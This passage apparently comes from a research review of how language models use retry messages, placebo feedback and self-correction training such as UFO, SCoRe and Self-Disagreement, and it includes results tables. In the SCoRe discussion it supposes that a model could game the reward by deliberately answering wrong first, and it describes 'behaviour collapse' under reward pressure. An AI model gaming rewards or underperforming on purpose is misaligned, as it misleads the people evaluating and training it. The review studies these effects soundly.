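Verma apparently had İşcan's study in mind when mentioning placebo-controlled work on models below 1.5 billion parameters. Verma's own experiment found no significant benefit from adding test output to a notice of failure. İşcan's main result is also fragile, since in a second sample of 60 combinations the model solved 3 tasks only with the placebo and 1 only with the real test cases. İşcan then ran follow-ups on tasks where the earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, where a diagnosis should be most useful. The two strongest kinds of feedback still did no better than a placebo.

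Another experiment shows that a comparison without a placebo can be misleading. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two Qwen models wrote test inputs meant to expose faulty programs. Real feedback identified which inputs had caught which faults. The placebo kept the totals but scrambled the links between inputs and faults, so the model could still tell roughly how well it was doing.

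The placebo lowered the share of faults caught by 6.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and raised it by 3.2 for Qwen3.5. Real feedback differed from the placebo by only 0.1 points for Qwen2.5 and 0.5 for Qwen3.5, which could easily be chance. Without the placebo, a researcher might have concluded that detailed feedback confuses one model and helps the other. In fact, both models were responding to the form of the prompt or to the totals. (In another comparison from the same study, real feedback beat the placebo by 2 points for Qwen2.5, so the details may have had some value.)

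### Choosing the placebo

A training experiment in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the choice of placebo can change the size of the effect. A small model is given a question, its own earlier answer and a stronger model's critique, and learns to produce the stronger model's improved answer. The small model gets no critiques when it is tested.

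To find out whether the content of the critiques matters, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained the model in three ways on about 10,000 problems, changing only the critiques and keeping the same problems, earlier answers and improved answers. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Critiques used in training | MATH-500 (%) | AMC23 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
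|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the model's error | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Written for an unrelated problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| The same generic text every time | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |

Specific critiques did best on all three tests. On AMC23, they beat unrelated critiques by 13.4 points but generic text by only 5. Unrelated critiques describe errors that the answer doesn't contain, and learning from them seems to have done harm. An experimenter who used only these shuffled critiques as a control would greatly overestimate the value of specific ones. Generic text is a safer control, although it can't account for the effects of detailed wording.

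The evidence that specific critiques beat generic ones is modest. AMC23 has 40 problems and AIME has 30, so the advantage is two problems on AMC23 and between one and two on AIME. Repeating the training three times reduces the noise from training but doesn't add problems to the tests.

The results are also about what a model learns from critiques, not how it uses a critique when it retries. Mismatched advice did work in Aphale and Singh's robot retries, perhaps because those failures had more in common than two unrelated mathematics problems do.

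### Tasks that leave room for an explanation

An explanation adds the most when the verdict leaves many possible answers open and the explanation contains information the model can use. Program translation is a good example. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, an early comparison of simple and detailed feedback, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models translate 560 programs from C++ to Python. Simple feedback contained only a statement that the translation was wrong and a request to correct it. Unit-test feedback also included a failed test and the value the program had returned.

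One of the programs counts the zeros at the end of a factorial. For 9!, which is 362,880, the right answer is 1, but the Python translation returned 1.8. It used ordinary division where C++ had rounded down to a whole number. Feedback that includes the 1.8 almost identifies this bug, but the message "wrong" gives no clue to it.

The conference version of *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) added a baseline in which the model wrote one new program after each failure. The table also includes results for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Codex is an older OpenAI model for code.

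| Condition | Translation, GPT-4 (%) | Translation, Codex (%) | MBPP, GPT-4 (%) | MBPP, Codex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 77.3 | 80.4 | 72.8 | 61.4 |
| One fresh program after a failure | 80.0 | 84.5 | 77.0 | 65.4 |
| Simple feedback | 80.9 | 89.3 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| Unit-test feedback | 88.8 | 91.6 | 80.6 | 69.4 |
| Unit-test feedback and explanation of the code | 90.4 | 92.5 | 80.4 | 69.8 |

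Adding test results to simple feedback raised GPT-4's translation score by 7.9 points, or about 44 programs. The only new information was which test had failed and what the program had returned, because the prompt already included all ten tests with their expected values. Codex gained 2.3 points from the same information, and GPT-3.5 gained 1.1.

On MBPP, test results added less than 2 points for all three of these models. One likely reason is that the models could see only one of the three tests for each task. If a program passed that test but failed a hidden one, the feedback showed no failure.

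Chen and colleagues conclude that debugging works better than discarding a wrong program and sampling another. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that test results help, because the baseline allowed only one fresh program while debugging could continue for up to ten turns. Most successful debugging ended within three turns, so three or more fresh programs would have been a fairer comparison.

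In the third task, writing database queries, the verdict wasn't held fixed, because there were no tests and the model had to judge whether its own query was right. Explaining the query raised Codex's accuracy from 77.5% to 80.8%, while simple feedback left it unchanged. The scores don't show whether the explanation helped Codex fix its errors or just notice them.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between open and multiple-choice answers more clearly. Models retried only their wrong answers, for up to ten rounds, with their earlier answers and all the feedback in view. In one condition the feedback was just "The answer is wrong!" In another, GPT-4.1 mini wrote detailed feedback using the correct answer and, where available, a full solution.

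Three Llama models scored 26.7 to 33.3 points higher on AIME with detailed feedback than with the bare verdict. Each AIME question has 1,000 possible answers. On GPQA, where each question has four options, the advantage was only 6.6 to 13.1 points. Llama-4-Maverick had reached about 86% on GPQA with the bare verdict, so detailed feedback could have added at most about 14 points.

The AIME advantage is eight to ten problems out of 30, which is large for such a small test. But the feedback has the same weakness as Renze and Guven's reflections. A program masked the final answer but left the intermediate steps, so a model could sometimes finish a solution that GPT-4.1 mini had mostly given it. The experiment shows that detailed feedback helps on hard mathematics when its writer knows the solution, but not that a model's own diagnosis would help.

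The content of feedback may matter most when a task has no single right answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models tried to improve responses that users had criticized. A large model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases when it saw the feedback and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. A user may want a shorter text or a different tone, and a model can't find that out by checking its work more carefully. But the models without feedback saw none of the user's message, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the complaint's details from the effect of learning that something was wrong.

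### Good feedback that models fail to use

The models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment left many errors uncorrected even when the writer of the feedback knew the answer. The researchers estimated the score each model would reach if it fully used the feedback. The best models finished 15 to 25 points below their estimated scores on AIME and 3 to 8 points below them on GPQA.

OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to the model's failure to use good feedback, depending on the test and the version. Most of the others came from feedback that was wrong or unclear. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the classifications. Some of the percentages rest on very few errors, though. For one version of Claude on GPQA, the split of 85.7% to 14.3% would fit just seven questions.

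Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour resistance to feedback, but it can also include inability. On one of their tasks, multiplication under an unfamiliar rule that treats ordinary numbers as if they were in base 16, no model exceeded 20% after ten rounds. A model could accept every correction on such a task and still get the next step wrong. The researchers also found that neither the model's confidence in its first answer nor its familiarity with the subject explained the problem.

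Small agents can have trouble with much simpler feedback. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely small models were to repeat a software command that had just failed. The error message's meaning reduced this tendency by less than one nat, while having the command's text in the transcript increased it by more than twenty nats. A clearer error message would need a far larger effect to overcome that.

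The models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment didn't make full use of the bare verdict either. Ruling out rejected options would give a perfect score on GPQA after three retries, yet Llama-4-Maverick finished at 96.5% after ten rounds of detailed feedback. On other multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to the same one or two options they had been told were wrong. The researchers then had two of the Llama models generate 25 answers in each round at a higher temperature, and a program discarded any final answer that had already failed. This gave higher scores on both multiple-choice and open questions than raising the temperature alone, even though the models received no better explanation of their errors.

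## Training models on bare retry messages

Models that keep returning to rejected answers may lack practice at retrying. Much of their reasoning training consists of single questions with single answers, which doesn't teach them to try something different after a failure. Several groups have tried to provide this practice through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

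### From retry loop to training task

A retry loop can serve as a training task with almost no change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, call their version Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO). The model answers a mathematics question, and the episode ends if the answer matches the key. Otherwise a program adds "Try Again" to the conversation and the model answers once more, usually up to a limit of five turns. The feedback is "unary" because "Try Again" is the only feedback message, so the model never sees a message saying that its answer is correct.

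A correct answer receives less reward the later it comes. Under the schedule that produced the shortest episodes, each extra turn halves the reward. Repeated answers also reduce the reward. If the model gives *E* different answers over *T* turns, the penalty is λ × (1 − *E*/*T*), where λ sets the strength. The penalty is 0.8λ for five identical wrong answers and zero for five different ones. PPO, a standard algorithm, then adjusts the model to increase its reward.

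In UFO, the answer key sets the reward, as it does in most training on problems with checkable answers, and also determines when the model receives "Try Again". An untrained model has only ordinary human usage to suggest that "try again" means "wrong". A UFO-trained model has received thousands of retry messages, all after errors, so it can learn that the message means its answer was wrong. Training never penalized it for dropping an answer, and the repetition penalty encouraged it to do so. If such a model answers the metals question with lead, which is wrong, it should readily change its answer after a retry message. It may well also abandon the right answer, tin, if a user types "try again", but the experiments don't test this because they never send the message after a right answer.

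### What the 14% measures

Liu, Wang and colleagues report that UFO training improved multi-turn accuracy by up to 14% over ordinary single-answer training. They measured this with oracle stopping and gave the UFO-trained model up to five turns. By their description, the comparison model gave five independent answers and succeeded if any was right. This is a much better control than a single answer because both models had five chances and the same checker.

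The 14% is the largest gap measured during training. In the summary of five models, the gains on the type of problem used for training are smaller.

| Model | Single-answer training (%) | UFO training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.8 | 83.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.7 | 88.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.1 | 93.0 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.9 | 64.8 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.7 | 92.2 | 5.5 |

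Most of the published scores are multiples of 1/128, which suggests samples of 128 questions. With samples that small, none of these gains is much more than two standard errors. But all five models improved, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is harder to tell what the gain consists of, because the two models were both trained and tested differently. The test format alone can greatly affect results. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave several models five attempts at a set of programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst model was 10.8 points with independent attempts and 51.7 with sequential attempts that included details of the failed tests. To isolate the effect of training, an experimenter has to give both models the same test.

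Liu, Wang and colleagues did this for the retry loop. When every model had five turns, those trained on five or ten turns did somewhat over 6% better (in relative terms) at their peak than the one trained on single answers. Their summary of the five models is also headed "5-turn success rate", so some of its comparison scores may come from the loop and not from independent answers. They don't report how the UFO-trained models do with five fresh attempts.

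Part of the benefit comes from less repetition. When the single-answer model failed a question five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times in about 70% of cases. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) found that telling models about their errors lowered the rate of repeated wrong answers by about 27 percentage points, but in five of six combinations of model and test, the models still repeated a wrong answer more often than independent sampling would have.

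On multiple-choice tests, such a gain may require little reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B scored 75.2% on MMLU before training, 66.8% after single-answer training and 85.2% after UFO. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing at random five times, with repeats allowed, would score 76%. The single-answer model scored below that, and closing this gap accounts for about half of UFO's 18-point lead over it. GPQA also normally has four options, and no version of any model scored above 63% on it.

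In a further experiment, Liu, Wang and colleagues replaced "Try Again" with a blank prompt in both training and testing. Peak performance was lower, and they put the benefit of the explicit message at more than 8%. A blank prompt still signaled a wrong answer, since another turn only ever followed an error. The words therefore seem to have helped by prompting the model to change course, not by adding information.

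### A result in the other direction

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller comparison in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with single answers and another in a retry loop, then tested each with eight turns and with eight separate answers. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. In the retry message, they told the model that its response was wrong or in the wrong form and asked it to reflect and try again.

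They tried three ways of rewarding a conversation that ends in a right answer:

- Reinforce every response in it, including the wrong ones.
- Reinforce only the last response.
- Reinforce every response, but pay 1/log₂(*t* + 1) for success on turn *t*, which comes to 1, 0.63 and 0.5 for the first three turns.

In the eight-turn test, none of these clearly beat single-answer training. With eight separate answers, the first two did clearly worse than single-answer training, and the declining reward did about as well as it.

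Liu, Song and colleagues explain this by saying that a mathematics problem already contains everything needed to solve it. In their view, a failed attempt shows only that one answer is wrong, so the model gains little from practising with its failures in view. This is a reasonable account of how little information a retry message carries, especially for questions with many possible answers. But it assumes that the model uses that information and drops the rejected answer. If single-answer training leaves a model repeating rejected answers, practice could help even though the message carries little information.

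The test settings make the result harder to interpret. The temperature was zero, so eight "independent" answers amount to little more than one. The single-answer model did about as well with these as it did with eight turns, so seven retries with a truthful verdict added almost nothing, as we would expect from a model that repeats itself.

It also means that the loss from multi-turn training was mostly in first answers. This is unsurprising with flat rewards, because a right answer on the eighth turn earns the same reward as one on the first. *Learning to Correct* (2026) points to a second cause. When the model's second attempt succeeds and the whole conversation is rewarded, training also reinforces the wrong first answer. Scoring each attempt separately made first attempts improve much faster.

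Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern in agents, which get much richer feedback than "try again". Multi-turn training had mainly taught the agents to recover from errors. The researchers placed models from before and after the training in identical situations. On a coding task, the trained model chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time, but this rose to 67.3% when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand.

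### Where the two results conflict

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. UFO uses a declining reward, and in an appendix Liu, Wang and colleagues describe all their training methods as about equal when the model gets one turn. Liu, Song and colleagues also found no clear loss with a declining reward. On GSM8K, the only test the two papers share, UFO raised the same 3B model's score from 93.0% to 95.3%, a gain small enough that it could easily be described as no obvious advantage.

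The studies disagree about whether training in a retry loop makes a model better at retry loops. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that it did on harder mathematics, while Liu, Song and colleagues found that it didn't on easier problems. Liu, Song and colleagues fairly object that UFO's headline result compares a loop with independent attempts, but this objection doesn't apply to the comparison in which every model had five turns. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier experiment, supports UFO's finding. After multi-attempt training, its small mathematics model scored 45.6% with one attempt and 53.8% with four, while a model trained on single answers improved only slightly with extra attempts.

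The repetition penalty could explain much of the difference, since only UFO has one. Running Liu, Song and colleagues' design with and without the penalty, on harder problems and at a temperature above zero, would probably show whether it does.

### Rewarding the reflection

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) adds a written reflection between the failure and the retry. When a model fails a task, it receives a message saying so, writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and tries again with that explanation in view. If the second attempt succeeds, training reinforces only the reflection, not the answer. This is meant to teach the model to reflect well in general without teaching it the particular task.

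Bensal and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A program can check the equation without an answer key. In function calling, the model must choose a software tool and fill in the right values, and the checker compares the result with a stored answer. They acknowledge that the test uses oracle stopping.

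The table averages their results over the models they trained.

| | Countdown, six models (%) | Function calling, four models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first try | 14.6 | 52.9 |
| Untrained, after second try | 19.4 | 56.3 |
| Trained, first try | 26.9 | 60.6 |
| Trained, after second try | 35.5 | 65.3 |

The reported average gains of 16.0 points on Countdown and 9.0 on function calling come from comparing trained and untrained models that both had two tries. This comparison is fair, but more than three quarters of each gain appeared on the first try, before the model had written any reflection. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general. A simpler possibility is that a useful reflection often contains much of the solution, so rewarding it in effect trains the model on the task. A comparison with ordinary training on the same questions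 would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The experiment has no control to show whether the reflection beats a plain second attempt. This is a serious omission, because blind resampling had matched or beaten self-repair in Verma's small code models. The earlier ceiling for independent attempts, which is 1 − (1 − *a*)² for two tries, gives a partial answer. Nine of the ten trained results are below this ceiling, often far below it, so a plain retry might have done as well or better. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown, which went from 8.8% to 17.8% when the ceiling was 16.8%. With 15,000 test questions, that one-point excess is probably real, which would mean that the verdict or the reflection added something to this model's results that fresh attempts could not.

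Other experiments do include a plain retry, with mixed results. *SRPO* (2026), a training method that also uses reflection, scored 7.5 points lower on AIME 2024 when the model retried without reflecting, a difference of about two of the 30 problems. Among untrained agents in *VRL-Bench*, Reflexion beat retrying without any memory of the failure in only four of six model-task combinations.

### The same message after every answer

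Before any of these methods, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained and tested models without telling them whether their first answers were right, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SCoRe, gives the model the same prompt after every first answer, right or wrong. The prompt warns that "there might be an error in the solution above" and asks the model to correct the error, "if any". Attempts are scored against the answer key during training, but the test measures intrinsic self-correction.

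Sending the prompt after correct answers as well as wrong ones creates a problem that UFO doesn't have. The model can earn high rewards by giving its best first answer and then leaving it unchanged, and it learned to do this in ordinary two-turn training. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) later reported a similar result in models that also process images. After standard training, adding "Wait" to prompt a second look raised accuracy only from 79.8% to 79.9%.

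SCoRe has two training stages to prevent this. The first rewards only the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore can't improve its score just by answering better the first time. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α × (second score − first score), where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With α = 10, a value from a later replication, the totals are:

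| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

A model could exploit this by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. There is little sign that it did, since first-answer accuracy rose on MATH and fell by only about two of the 164 programming problems on HumanEval. The last two columns below are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed.

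| Test and model | First answer (%) | Second answer (%) | Right answers kept (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.6 | 41.4 | 70 | 10 |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 98 | 15 |
| HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 53.7 | 56.7 | 91 | 17 |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 94 | 32 |

On MATH, SCoRe training changed the effect of the second attempt from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, an improvement of 15.6. Of this, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. SCoRe had mostly taught the model to keep its right answers, which oracle stopping does automatically. Under oracle stopping, the second attempt would have added 4.6 points before training and 5.8 after, an improvement of only 1.2. HumanEval is better evidence of learning to correct errors, because most of the improvement there came from fixing more of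 them.

The practical benefit is smaller than 15.6 points. The same model trained only on single answers scored 61.8% on MATH with its first answer. SCoRe's second answer was 2.6 points better, or 13 problems out of 500, but required generating two answers. SCoRe looked better when combined with majority voting. Voting over 32 independent answers per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 and correcting each once, also 32 answers in total, raised it by 10.5. Neither approach used a checker, so the comparison is fair.

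### Arguing with the trained model

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) tested SCoRe under more pressure by repeating its training on two open models and having other models argue against their answers. Each challenge contained an argument and often a rival answer, so it was far from a bare retry message. But the challenges followed both right and wrong answers, and none revealed whether the answer was right.

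In one version of the test, every model received the same first answers to 327 questions and the same objections from 17 challengers. The table covers the cases where exactly one side was right and includes the researchers' own method, Self-Disagreement.

| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge (%) | Accepted a right challenge to a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.4 | 84.0 |
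| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.6 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 24.8 | 93.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 31.9 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4 | 63.0 |

SCoRe training barely changed how the models responded to an argument. This suggests that learning to keep right answers after one fixed prompt may not carry over to cases when a user argues back. The result doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues, who used other models and never showed them a rival answer.

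In Self-Disagreement, the model answers, writes the best case it can against its own answer in a separate conversation, and then rules on that case before answering again. Training rewards right answers and right rulings, and penalises giving up a right answer as much as refusing a valid correction. The model faces an objection after every answer, whereas in UFO's training it faces one only after a wrong answer. Abbasloo and Cheng chose to object every time because a model opposed only when wrong "would never need to tell a sound challenge from an unsound one".

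Part of the benefit didn't depend on what the challenge said. On Qwen3-8B, the full method raised accuracy after a challenge by an average of 5.9 points across nine benchmarks, while a version with challenges unrelated to the answer raised it by 2.7 points. So training on uninformative challenges can help if they follow right answers as well as wrong ones, though less than training on real arguments.

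Even models trained with the full method improved little when they reconsidered their answers. On the nine benchmarks, where each model faced its own objections, the trained Qwen model scored 55.6% on first answers and 55.9% after the challenge, while the untrained one fell from 53.3% to 50.0%. The trained Gemma model rose from 36.9% to 37.8%, and the untrained one fell from 27.0% to 19.9%.
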